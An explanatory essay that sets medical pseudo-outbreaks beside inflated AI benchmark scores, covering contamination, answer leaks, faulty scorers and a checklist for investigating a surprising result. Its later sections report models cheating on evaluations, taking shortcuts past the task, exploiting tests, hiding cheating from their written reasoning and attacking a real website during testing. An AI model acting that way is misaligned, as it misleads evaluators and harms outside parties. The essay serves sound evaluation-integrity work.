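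When the auditors put the records in order, they saw that complications came in bursts. These seemed to follow whoever had examined the patients after surgery, not any particular surgeon. The forms had no space for the examiner's name, but the auditors recognised the handwriting. One nurse had recorded 152 very similar infections, all diagnosed a week after surgery, treated with the same two antibiotics and gone by the next visit. When clinicians asked a surgeon to examine patients with supposed infections during the audit, the surgeon found only the mild inflammation of normal healing. The auditors excluded all 152 as misdiagnosed.

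Gaps in training and the clinic's supplies help explain the nurse's mistake. Staff felt well trained in the operation but unsure how a healing wound should look. They had taken a course on sexually transmitted infections, and the antibiotics in a nearby drawer were the ones used for those infections. Wound dressings were scarce or in another room. The scoring rules then made the complications look worse, because any complication treated with antibiotics counted as at least moderate, however mild the symptoms. Even without the 152 cases, the rate was 8.6 per 100 operations. It fell to 4.5 after the clinic retrained its staff, though the auditors can't be sure the retraining was the reason.

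### Coincidence

Sometimes every test result and diagnosis is correct, and the only mistake is thinking that the cases are connected. Blane, Raven and colleagues (2024) studied a hospital in Cambridge, England, in *Evaluating the impact of genomic epidemiology of methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus (MRSA)*. They sequenced the first sample from each of 823 people carrying MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium that often spreads in hospitals. Over a year, they found 38 clusters in which patients had been on the same ward at the same time but carried unrelated strains. Twenty of these clusters had two patients, and the largest had eight.

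An older method, which sorts the bacteria into types by comparing a few genes, would have ruled out transmission in only 20 of the 38 clusters. In six clusters all the patients had the same common type, and in another 12 at least two patients shared a type. The most common type accounted for 36% of all carriers' MRSA, so two unrelated carriers would both have it by chance about one time in eight. Whole-genome sequencing could tell the strains apart because it compares far more of the DNA.

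Sequencing also identified 17 occasions on which MRSA probably had spread in the hospital, so it helped confirm outbreaks as well as dismiss them. Its effect on false outbreaks was modest. The hospital scaled back six of the 38 investigations, which spared it extra screening and closed beds. In many of the others there was little to scale back, because the cluster was small or screening had already found no more cases. The researchers also ran the sequencing only about once a week, so some results came too late to be useful.

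### Why testing the same specimen again can fail

Repeating a test can give the same wrong answer each time, as a Dutch hospital found in 2021. Flipse, Tromp and colleagues (2022), in *Pseudo-Outbreak of Bordetella parapertussis Caused by Contaminated Swabs in the Netherlands*, report that the hospital detected a milder relative of the pertussis bacterium in 12 children in the paediatric department, then in other patients and in staff. The laboratory's control samples all gave correct results, and nobody found contamination on its surfaces or equipment. Two other laboratories tested the original specimens and DNA, partly with a different test kit, and also detected the bacterium.

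All three laboratories were right that the specimens contained its DNA, but the DNA had come from the swabs. The hospital finally tested unused swabs and found the DNA on their tips. It then used swabs from a clean batch to retest the 23 staff who had tested positive, and 22 were now negative. Investigators found that someone had accidentally used a swab from the suspect batch for the remaining positive test.

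A repeat test can only expose errors made after the point in the process where it restarts. *Healthcare-Associated Invasive Mould Diseases* (Imbert, Unsworth and colleagues, 2026) notes that reanalysing the original specimen can expose mould contamination in a laboratory incubator, but if the sampling device is the source, the second culture will also be positive. Even a laboratory error can go undetected in a repeat test if it happened early enough. In San Diego, staff put ground tissue from the first two patients on fresh plates and the yeast grew, because the broth had already introduced it into the tissue.

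To confirm a result, investigators need a fresh specimen or a different method, and whichever they use must avoid the suspected error. The twenty-third Dutch staff member gave a fresh specimen, but on a contaminated swab. A second PCR kit is nominally a different method, but it would still detect stray DNA. Culture detects only live organisms, so it would not have picked up the DNA on the Dutch swabs, which the manufacturer had irradiated. But the yeast in the South African gel was alive, and culture was the test that gave the false results there. A blood test for antibodies is more independent of such errors because it measures the patient's immune response rather than what is on the swab.

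The same problem arises with AI evaluations. If a model has seen the answers to a test, it will keep scoring high when the test is repeated, even by another organisation. Using new questions is like taking a fresh specimen, provided they haven't leaked in the same way.

An independent method is often slower. Pertussis takes 7 to 14 days to grow in culture, too long to wait before treating a patient who may infect others. CDC advises taking specimens for culture from at least some patients at the start of a suspected outbreak, while the response goes ahead. It also suggests testing for other causes at the same time, since otherwise investigators who get a negative culture will have lost two weeks and still have no explanation.

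### Clues outside the test

In many of these cases, someone had reason to doubt the results before any confirmatory test came back. The Dutch investigators were surprised to see infections among staff who wore masks and kept their distance, in a department where every patient had a private room and no other respiratory infection was increasing. In Iowa, the doctor thought the extra bacterium made no sense in patients who already had a clear diagnosis.

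Comparison with other places can be just as informative. Skin swabs from 22 patients at a dermatology clinic in Washington State grew a mould that rarely infects healthy people. Yomogida, Laskowski and colleagues, in *Pseudo-Outbreak of Purpureocillium lilacinum Skin Infections at a Dermatology Clinic*, found that the clinic had submitted 28 of the 30 positive specimens that a commercial laboratory received from the state in 2024. Other clinics in the region had no cases, and the patients' rashes did not look like infections with this mould. Staff had been wetting the swabs with saline from squeeze bottles that they refilled but never cleaned, and all six bottles that investigators collected contained the mould.

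New Hampshire had similar clues. No infants in the hospital or the surrounding area had pertussis, although unvaccinated babies should have been among the first to catch it, and cases in the community had not increased. When investigators later interviewed 120 of the suspected cases, 25 said they had never had a cough, and 33 of the 95 who had coughed had never had a classic symptom. Investigators could have learned most of this in May 2006 by asking. But a positive PCR result alone met the case definition, so patients without a cough counted as cases when they could have counted as evidence against the test.

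Such clues have limits. The Dutch children had symptoms resembling whooping cough, as sick children often do, so examining them would not have exposed the error. Many of the South African patients were seriously ill, which may be why their doctors believed the yeast mattered. Clues like these can also show that a surprising result is real. *Challenges and clinical relevance of molecular detection of Bordetella pertussis* describes a rise in the share of positive pertussis tests at one South African site in August 2014. Investigators suspected contamination but found none when they checked the laboratory's systems and took 32 samples from surfaces in the hospital and clinic. They also interviewed 17 patients with positive tests, 11 of whom had symptoms that met the clinical definition of pertussis, and concluded that the increase was real.

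### A cluster whose source nobody found

Investigators don't always find the error. In late 2024, laboratory cultures of sputum (mucus coughed up from the lungs) from four pneumonia patients at a hospital in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, grew *Yersinia enterocolitica*, a bacterium that usually causes stomach illness from contaminated food. The patients were on four different wards, and none had stomach symptoms. Plipat, Fiddner and colleagues (2026), in *A pseudo-outbreak of Yersinia enterocolitica in sputum cultures*, report that the four strains had at most two differences across the whole genome, so they very probably had a common source.

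A match like that can't show whether the patients were infected, because four people who caught the same strain and four specimens contaminated from the same bottle would look alike in the sequencing. The investigators checked both possibilities. The patients had no shared activities, risky foods or contact with animals, and no staff member had cared for all four. Cultures from the laboratory, the patients' rooms, the supply areas and unused sputum containers were all negative. The culture plates came from four separate batches, and a review of how staff collected and processed the specimens found no mistakes.

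The investigators still concluded that the results came from contamination, mainly because the bacterium did not fit the patients' illness. This seems the most likely explanation, but the evidence is weaker than in the Dutch and South African cases, where investigators found the contaminated product and saw the false results stop. A contaminated source can also pass its first inspection, as the San Diego broth did. Doctors had adjusted two patients' antibiotics after seeing the results. The hospital reported the sputum containers and the culture materials to the US Food and Drug Administration as possible sources, although it had no proof that either was contaminated.

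## How AI evaluations produce abilities that are not there

An AI evaluation can go wrong at several points before anyone reads the result. The model may have seen the questions in training. It may be able to find the answers during the run, or the harness may include them in its prompt. The scorer may accept incorrect work. Evaluators may also have changed the tools, prompts or computing power between models, so that the scores don't measure the same thing. These faults differ in how much they raise a score and what evidence they leave. Several have affected SWE-bench Verified, which for about 18 months was a standard test of how well models repair software.

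### Test items in the training data

In 2023, the engineer Horace He reported that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on the programming contest site Codeforces, but none of ten recent easy ones. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) describes a public register of data contamination, which is the presence of test data in a model's training data. The register had 566 entries on 91 datasets, including some reports that found no contamination.

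Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the issue and the code as it stood before programmers fixed it, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests check whether the fix works and whether it has broken anything else. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark to remove faulty ones.

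The projects are public, including the later versions that contain the fixes, so companies that train models on public code also train on many of the answers. Even a model that can't reproduce a fix may benefit, because on some tasks it is enough to have memorized the name the programmers gave a new function.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description never mentioned. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`,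 which the description doesn't mention, so a correct fix fails if it uses another name.

Faults like these lower the score of a model that has never seen the answers. They also make contamination easier to spot, because a model that passes such a task has probably learned the missing detail somewhere else. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the software project involved, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

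Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark. The best score had risen by about the same amount in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so contamination could be large enough to look like half a year of progress. OpenAI did not show that contamination was the cause, and a model may sometimes guess a likely function name.

To find out whether other companies' models had the same problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini 3 Flash could give details of both from just a task's identification number. Because GPT-5 had been given the answers, another model checked that its questions had not revealed too much. The results are good evidence that exposure was widespread, but it is hard to estimate from them how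 much it raised any model's score, because OpenAI published examples and not a count of the tasks each model remembered.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same. It switched to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases there, and no model produced a complete fix word for word.

### How much contamination adds

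Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, tried to measure the effect on SWE-bench Verified. They could not look inside the training data of closed models, so they built a tool that combines two kinds of indirect evidence. It first tests whether a model has seen a project's code. The tool shows the model snippets from the project and counts how often the model supplies the exact next word, using only words that are rare in other projects and hard to guess from the context. Suppose a model that had never seen the project would get each snippet right with probability P₀. Its chance of getting at least *k* out of *n* right would be

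*p* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) P₀ⁱ (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*.

If P₀ is 0.1, for example, a model that wasn't trained on the project would get six or more out of 20 right only about 1% of the time, so six right answers would be strong evidence that the project was in the training data. The tool then checks whether the fix was still in the project's code just before the model's training data ends. If both checks are positive, it counts the task as contaminated.

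Wu and colleagues first tested this detection method on three open models with known training data. It achieved an AUC of about 0.9, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They then applied it to the ten best entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. For most of these entries, it flagged 326 of the 500 tasks. Removing the flagged tasks lowered the entries' overall success rates by 5% to 12% in relative terms, so a fall from 50% to 45% would count as 10%.

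The cuts were largest on hard tasks. All ten entries lost at least 20% on tasks that take a person one to four hours. Wu and colleagues put the losses on easier tasks below 10%, but three of their results range from 10.7% to 13.6%.

The result for hard tasks comes from very few tasks. One entry that used Claude 4 Sonnet solved 14 of 42 (33%) before the flagged tasks were removed and 6 of 25 (24%) afterwards. If it had solved three more of the 25, there would have been no drop. The agreement among the ten entries is also weaker evidence than it looks, because seven of them used Claude 4 models and all ten faced much the same tasks. Many of the "clean" tasks also involve bugs whose fix later disappeared from the code or changed beyond recognition, and such bugs may be harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

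The effect also varies a lot between models and tests. Wu and colleagues found that it shrank from 42.5% for a model released in 2023 to 5.2% for one released in 2025, which they take as a sign that newer models are better at fixing bugs they haven't seen. On a set of Java tasks, by contrast, one entry went from solving 20 of 128 to 4 of 58, a 56% drop in its success rate. Exposure to a fix also doesn't guarantee success. The top ten entries consistently failed 30 tasks whose fixes the tool had marked as seen, and in 16 of them the models looked for the bug in the wrong place.

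A controlled experiment avoids some of these difficulties, though only for small models. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary worked problems and another on the same kind of problems plus half the questions from six benchmarks, with solutions. The first copy averaged 38.4% on the benchmarks and the second 47.2%, so contamination added almost nine points.

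Old contamination may not explain a sudden jump in scores, because it raises the scores of earlier models too. If two models both trained on the same public fixes, a large gap between them needs another explanation, unless the newer model saw more of the fixes or remembers them better.

### Contamination without a jump

In July 2026, the developers of Soofi S, an open model for German and English, disclosed that they had accidentally trained it on questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They had meant to use rephrased versions of the training portions of 25 benchmarks, but GPQA has no training portion. Its creators published it as a single block, which the hosting site Hugging Face labels "train" by default, and the developers' software relied on that label. The developers write in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) that checking the label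 "was our responsibility".

The model's score on the hardest part of GPQA rose from 32.3% to 43.4% in the last phase of training. The developers had been watching for sudden jumps on any one test and saw none. The score climbed gradually, and the 11-point gain looked normal next to gains of 18 points on a programming test and 9 on a test of science and mathematics. Some of the 11 points may be real learning, but nobody has trained a version of the model without the leaked questions to find out.

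Outsiders found the mistake by reading the training data, which they could do only because the developers had published it. The developers withdrew the GPQA results, recalculated the averages that included them, and found that the same mistake had let three other tests into the data, none of which they had used for scoring. Their software now accepts only data on an approved list and screens the final mixture for runs of words that also appear in the tests. The list addresses what went wrong, but the screen is weaker protection because rephrasing removes many of the shared runs.

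### Answers within reach during the run

A model that can search the web or read files may come across the answers while it works, as Claude did when it read the file history left by earlier attempts. This contamination usually leaves better evidence than contamination from training data, because a full transcript, if the harness keeps one, shows which pages the model opened and which files it read.

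Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, looked for this and other openings in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on tests of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They argue that people who call a score "contaminated" often conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether the model could have trained on the answers, whether it could reach them during the run, and whether the harness itself exposed them. They examined nine test setups and rated each possible route to the answers as open, partly open, closed or unknown. They rated a route as closed only if they had complete evidence that it was, and as unknown if evidence was missing.

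| Route to the answers | Open | Partly open | Unknown | Closed | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval during the run | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exposure by the harness | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Even when a model could have looked up the answers to a test, it may not have done so. To see how easy retrieval would be, Yang and colleagues ran 40 web searches for 20 SWE-bench Verified tasks. In 35 of the searches, a page related to the task appeared in the first ten results. Seven searches led directly to the solution, and another 23 led part of the way. But the researchers did not confirm any case of an audited agent retrieving an answer. In the leaderboard's records, one agent visited copies of GAIA, a test for general assistants, 29 times. The audited GAIA entry used a different agent, so they left that case as unknown.

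There were so many unknowns partly because transcripts were missing. The audit also did not try to measure how much any of these routes had raised a score. The finding that all nine setups were open to contamination is therefore a good reason to read the transcripts of a surprising run, but not much reason to dismiss its score.

In some tests, it is hard to say what counts as retrieval. If the task is to find something on the live web, looking things up is part of the skill. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) suggest putting dates on such tasks and their reference answers, and blocking outside access when a test runs on its own private websites.

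### Answers supplied by the harness

The harness can also reveal the answers without the model looking for them. Reference solutions or details of the hidden tests may end up in the prompt, the worked examples or the agent's instructions. A model that uses them may be following its instructions exactly.

All four cases that Yang and colleagues confirmed were of this kind. Three, in tests of web assistance, scientific programming and airline customer service, were present in the current version of the software. The fourth, in a set of programming olympiad problems, was in an older version. Two auditors first worked independently and agreed on the incident rating for only four of the nine setups. They settled the other five by reviewing the evidence together, so the confirmations involved some judgement.

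An evaluator can usually tell whether a harness leaked answers by reading the prompts and code in the version that produced the score, since later changes may have fixed or introduced a leak. A leak in a shared harness tends to raise the score of every model that runs on it. If an old model's score jumps on the same day as a new one's, the harness is a likely cause.

Clues in a prompt aren't always a flaw in the evaluation. Yang and colleagues found that 31.7% of the SWE-bench Verified issues they studied named a file that needed changing. So did 28.6% of similar issues from the same projects that were not in the benchmark, because people who report bugs often say where they think the problem is.

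This matters when someone compares a benchmark with fresh tasks to look for signs that a model has memorized the benchmark. Yang and colleagues dropped every pair of issues in which either issue named the correct file, which left 100 pairs. GPT-4.1 then identified a correct file within three guesses for 71% of the benchmark issues and 61% of the others. The ten-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from −3 to +23, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, it may still reflect clearer writing, since OpenAI had selected the benchmark's issues partly for being well specified.

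### Scorers that pass wrong work

Suppose a model really solves a share *p* of the tasks. The scorer passes a share *f* of its wrong attempts and rejects a share *r* of its right ones. The expected score is then

*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If an evaluation passes 10% of wrong attempts and fails no correct ones, a model that solves 80% of the tasks scores 82%, while one that solves none scores 10%. False passes therefore distort the score most when the true ability is low, as it often is in tests of dangerous abilities. They make a new model look better than an old one with the same ability only if the new model's wrong attempts pass more often, perhaps because they are more polished or because the model has found a shortcut.

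A false pass shows up as a mismatch between the transcript and the verdict. The models that Hamin and Edelman studied, for example, crashed a server and got credit for a more skilful attack. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, cite studies in which language models used as scorers preferred longer answers and gave weight to citations and formatting whether or not the content was right. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, note that the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, had already reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it acted as its own evaluator.

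We know much less about how often scorers pass wrong work. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, mention cases from METR of models exploiting visible tests or the evaluation software, but warn that these examples arose under particular conditions and don't show how common the behaviour is. People also have less reason to look for false passes, because a pass suggests that the system is working, while a capable model's failure on an easy task makes an evaluator want to know why.

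### Scorers that reject good work

Dong and colleagues' own audit is one-sided in this way by design, because they re-examined only runs that had been scored as failures. The 150 runs came from five benchmarks in which a model uses a web browser or a desktop computer by clicking and typing, and a program then checks the result. Two language models labelled all 150 runs, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the language models disagreed.

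The auditors concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts, or 15.3%, were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 runs, the model did the task but the checker failed to recognise it. In the other seven, the task was broken. One task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery, and another depended on a web search that ended at a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. The error rate differed widely between benchmarks. The auditors found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs on WorkArena, which checks records in business software, and five in 23 runs on WebArena.

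The auditors looked at no successful runs, so they can't say how often the same checkers pass wrong work. They did show that scorers can hide ability, which can cause a false alarm later. If a model scores 40% and a tenth of its recorded failures are really successes, it has solved 46% of the tasks. If the scorer is then repaired before the next model is tested, a model with exactly the same ability will seem to have gained six points. Claude Opus 4.5's score more than doubled after the CORE-Bench repairs, which could have caused a much larger scare if a new model had been the first one tested after them.

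### Comparisons in which something else changed

Small evaluation settings can affect a score more than the difference between two generations of models. Soofi S scored 9.8% when its developers first ran it on a mathematics test called Minerva-500. The harness was cutting off each answer at the first blank line or after 1,024 tokens, often before the model had reached its conclusion. When the developers removed the blank-line rule and raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the score rose to 79.4%. The same changes raised the score of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, from 5.6% to 64.0%.

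The developers reran every model with the corrected settings, so their comparison was fair. If they had fixed the harness and tested only the newest model, they would have reported a gain of about 70 points over its predecessors. The mathematical ability behind the 79.4% would have been real, but they would have wrongly presented it as new.

Changes to the scaffold, meaning the tools around a model, usually have smaller effects. Six of the leaderboard entries that Wu and colleagues examined used Claude 4 Sonnet with different scaffolds. The entries solved between 352 and 384 of the 500 tasks, or 70.4% to 76.8%. That 6.4-point spread is slightly larger than the gain that OpenAI described over six months. Anyone comparing the best entry for one model with an average entry for another could mistake a better scaffold for a better model.

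Evaluators sometimes publish the information readers need to avoid this mistake, but readers who see only a chart of the scores will miss it. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI notes that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, marks the benchmark as "Flawed", and explains that it uses 484 of the 500 tasks. Its scores from before and after the upgrade are not directly comparable with each other, or with those of a developer who ran all 500 tasks.

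The choice of tasks can also make contamination look worse than it is. Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it came out, while similar models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Memorization doesn't explain the whole gap, because SWE-bench Pro's tasks are longer and harder by design. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge this, even though they argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible and attributing the whole gap to memorization would support their case.

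### What "none detected" means

A finding of no contamination depends on the method evaluators used, and two methods can give very different results for the same questions. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) checked 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. When they searched the web for each question together with its answer, they flagged 13.8% of the questions. When they hid a word or a wrong answer option and asked six models to fill the gap, they flagged an average of 72.5%.

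Neither figure is the share of questions that the models had trained on. A web search can find questions that were not in the training data and miss questions that were. The higher figure is probably too high, because Reddy and Karmakar compare the models' success at filling in a missing word with random guessing from the whole vocabulary, and anyone who knows the subject can often work out the word from the rest of the sentence. Wu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by choosing words that cannot be guessed from the context. When they removed that precaution in one test, the share of unseen projects that their tool wrongly flagged rose from zero to 32%.

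Many older detectors rely on how confident a model is in each word, on the theory that it will be more confident about text it saw in training. Wu and colleagues ran four of these detectors on SWE-bench Verified with models whose training data they knew, and the detectors did little better than guessing. Developers of closed models often don't release these confidence figures.

Later training can also hide the evidence of contamination. Wang and colleagues tried ten detectors on small models that they had deliberately contaminated. The best initially had an average AUC of 0.89. A short period of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and gets rewards for right answers, removed much of the evidence and made the detectors less accurate, even though the practice problems were clean. The contaminated model kept much of its advantage, still scoring five points higher than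 an uncontaminated one given the same training. When they instead contaminated a model that could already reason well, as the last step of its training, almost all the detectors performed close to chance. A review of 55 studies, cited by Landgrebe and Smith, concluded that no existing method is consistently reliable across types of contamination, stages of training and levels of access to the model.

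Before relying on a detector, evaluators can test it on cases where they know the answer. Yang and colleagues did this with a program meant to recognise when a model had reproduced part of an original fix. The program reported a match in only 3 of 168 outputs. When people read a sample of the outputs, they found five that seemed to reproduce a fix, and the program had caught only one of them. Its other two matches were false. Yang and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion from the program's results about how often models remember fixes.

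## The checks, in order

Nine checks can distinguish most causes of a surprising score. It makes sense to start with the ones that take the least work and depend on evidence that may soon disappear. New runs can overwrite old logs, test environments are often deleted when a run ends, and a developer may replace a model version within days. Later checks can also spoil the evidence for earlier ones. For example, if someone repairs a faulty scorer without keeping a copy, nobody can later show which answers the old version would have passed. The easier checks also make the harder ones more useful, because evaluators who have read the transcripts know which leak to close.

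Official guidance covers how to run an evaluation more fully than what to do with a strange result. The guidance from NAAIMES (2026), the international network that recommends preregistration, does not cover how to interpret results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked for comments on its own draft guidance until March 2026. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

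| Check | Rough time | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the evidence and take precautions | Minutes to hours | Logs, harness and test environment |
| 2. Write down what happened | About an hour | Results and settings |
| 3. Read the successful transcripts | One to several days | Full transcripts and intended solutions |
| 4. Regrade by hand | One to several days | The model's answers, the scorer's code and people who know the subject |
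| 5. Repeat in separate sessions | Hours to days | The same model version |
| 6. Close the leak, rerun, then try fresh tasks | Days for the rerun, weeks for new tasks | Control of the test environment and people to write tasks |
| 7. Run controls | Hours to days | A weaker model and some altered tasks |
| 8. Measure the ability another way | Days to weeks | A second test, often with specialist staff |
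| 9. Have outsiders replicate the result | Weeks | Model access and a legal agreement |

These times are rough estimates for a test of 100 tasks run by people who already know it. Some checks can overlap. For example, people can read transcripts during the day and leave repeat runs and controls going overnight.

### Saving the evidence and writing down what happened

Evaluators should first copy everything that produced the score, including the transcripts, the files the model left behind, the exact model version, the prompts, and the code of the harness and scorer. People also need the context of a run to interpret its log, such as the token limit and the tools the model had, according to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff from AISI, CAISI, METR and other groups. Such details are easy to lose track of. CAISI ran SWE-bench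 Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading transcripts the others had posted, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

Evaluators should also take provisional measures at this stage. Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, found in 2026 that some models had attacked a real website during its evaluations. A fictional company in one scenario shared its name with a real internet domain, and the test environment had internet access. Irregular disabled the evaluation and reviewed all relevant logs, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. If a model may be attacking someone's server, evaluators should cut the connection at once. If there is only a high score, they can copy the test environment before shutting it down, which may erase files.

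Most of the other checks depend on saving evidence, although saving it doesn't rule out any explanation. Outside evaluators can save their own logs, but they have to ask the developer to keep the model version available.

The next step is to write down what happened without explaining it. "Version X solved 45 of 100 tasks, one attempt each, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens" is an observation, whereas "the model has learned to find software flaws" and "the answers leaked" are explanations. Anyone who starts from either explanation will tend to read the transcripts with it in mind. The note should also record the forecast and anything that differed from the predecessor's test. The token limit is worth including because AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes both measured ability and how fast the best models seem to be improving.

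Sometimes this settles the matter, for example if the note shows that the new model had ten attempts at each task and the old one had one. More often, it gives evaluators a list of differences to investigate. It also lets them choose their categories before they start reading. AISI's open-source tool for reviewing long runs, described in *Transect* (2026), similarly uses a list of labels that evaluators wrote in advance. It divides a run into phases, labels each phase from the list, and links the labels to the parts of the transcript they came from.

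### Reading the successful transcripts

Evaluators should read the successes first, because they are trying to explain why the model succeeded so often. For each one, they need to find the step that solved the task and work out whether the model derived it, looked it up or already knew it. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking closely at successes that took suspiciously few steps, and at cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones.

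*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) gives a clear example from CORE-Bench. A task told the model to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the resulting graph. GPT-5.4 opened the plotting script, where the labels were written out, and never ran the three scripts. A case from a hacking test was harder to judge. Claude Opus 4.6 used a secret key to break into a program without having looked for the key, apparently because it remembered it from its training data. The human grader and two AI reviewers all rated this as only a potential flaw. The key is public, so a real attacker might know it too, but the success shows little about whether the model could break into a program it had never seen.

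Readers also need the exact instructions the model was given, because a model that looks up an answer may not be breaking any rule. CAISI found that its prompts for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, did not tell models not to search for solutions online. Solving an exercise that way is still poor evidence of hacking skill, but it would be unfair to call it disobedience.

Asking the model whether it cheated is not a substitute for reading the transcript. In the tests described in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often left it out of their written reasoning. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1%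 for GPT-5.4. Many of these attempts may have failed, and AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its detector may have missed some.

Reading takes time. AISI once analysed 6,390 transcripts from its safety evaluations, many of them as long as dozens of pages, as AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes. Some newer evaluations use 100 million tokens or more on a single task. If there are too many transcripts for people to read, they can read a sample, and Mohl and colleagues calculated how large it should be. Suppose 5% of transcripts contain a flaw and a reader notices 80% of the flaws. The chance of reading 75 transcripts and finding nothing is then

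(1 − 0.05 × 0.8)⁷⁵ = 0.96⁷⁵ ≈ 0.047.

So if a reader finds nothing in 75 transcripts, a flaw rate of 5% or more is unlikely. An AI reviewer that detects only half the flaws would need about 120. Both figures assume the transcripts are independent, but several attempts at the same task may share a flaw. Sampling is also of little use for rare events. Irregular's incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. Even a reader who missed nothing would need about 30,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing an event that occurs once in 10,000. If a surprising score rests on 45 successes, it is better to read all 45 than to sample them.

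AI reviewers can help decide which transcripts people should read first. Mohl and colleagues compared their reviewers with human graders on whether a model had access to the answers. A reviewer based on GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the cases that people had found, but also flagged 16% of the transcripts with no such access. A reviewer based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42% and wrongly flagged 5%. On a hacking benchmark, the reviewers flagged almost every run, probably because the task involves looking for things one isn't supposed to see.

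CAISI starts with "overzealous" reviewers and has people check what they flag. It gives the reviewers the intended solution and can ask them to flag any success that took a different route. AISI goes further for the capability results it publishes, and has people review transcripts to make sure that cheating has not inflated the results. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results.

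Evaluators should read the predecessor's transcripts too, including its failures. Mohl and colleagues mention a model in AISI's case study that refused about 30% of its tasks by submitting a refusal as its answer. If a predecessor did this and the new model doesn't, the score will rise even if the new model is no more skilled.

Reading the transcript carefully can reveal that the model found the answer during the run, that a tool broke, or that the model refused. It is much worse at detecting memorized answers, because a model can write plausible reasoning for a solution it already knew. The transcript also may not show that the scorer was wrong.

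### Regrading by hand

To find scorer faults, someone who knows the subject has to examine the model's output and decide whether the model did the task. Ideally, evaluators regrade every success and at least a sample of the failures, for both the new model and its predecessor. If they recheck only the new model's successes, its score can only fall, and the comparison will be unfair.

The graders should not know what the scorer decided or what their colleagues suspect. Dubois and colleagues recommend this blinding for people who check an AI reviewer's work, with several graders where the judgement is subjective. AI graders need it at least as much. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, had one model look for errors in three pieces of work and a second model judge its findings. The second model saw the first one's reasoning and confirmed all 15 findings, including some debatable ones.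 A third model then reviewed the confirmed findings and also accepted all 15. The experiment is tiny, but it shows that a chain of reviewers can add no scrutiny.

Some wrong answers pass because the test is too easy. One task that Mohl and colleagues examined requires a program that reads an image and outputs a digit from 0 to 9. In one run, the model submitted a script that always returned the same digit. The script failed, but it had a one in ten chance of passing. CAISI suggests adding hidden tests with different values, which a fixed answer would fail. Evaluators can run these tests on saved answers without using the model again.

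Regrading can't show where a correct answer came from, so a memorized fix will pass. It can also be slow if the task needs an expert. Checking a short program may take minutes, but checking a laboratory protocol might require someone to carry it out.

### Repeating the test in separate sessions

Evaluators then rerun the tasks with the same model version and settings. Each attempt needs a fresh conversation and a clean copy of the files, so nothing carries over from earlier attempts. If the score drops sharply, the first result may have depended on leftover files, a temporary fault or luck.

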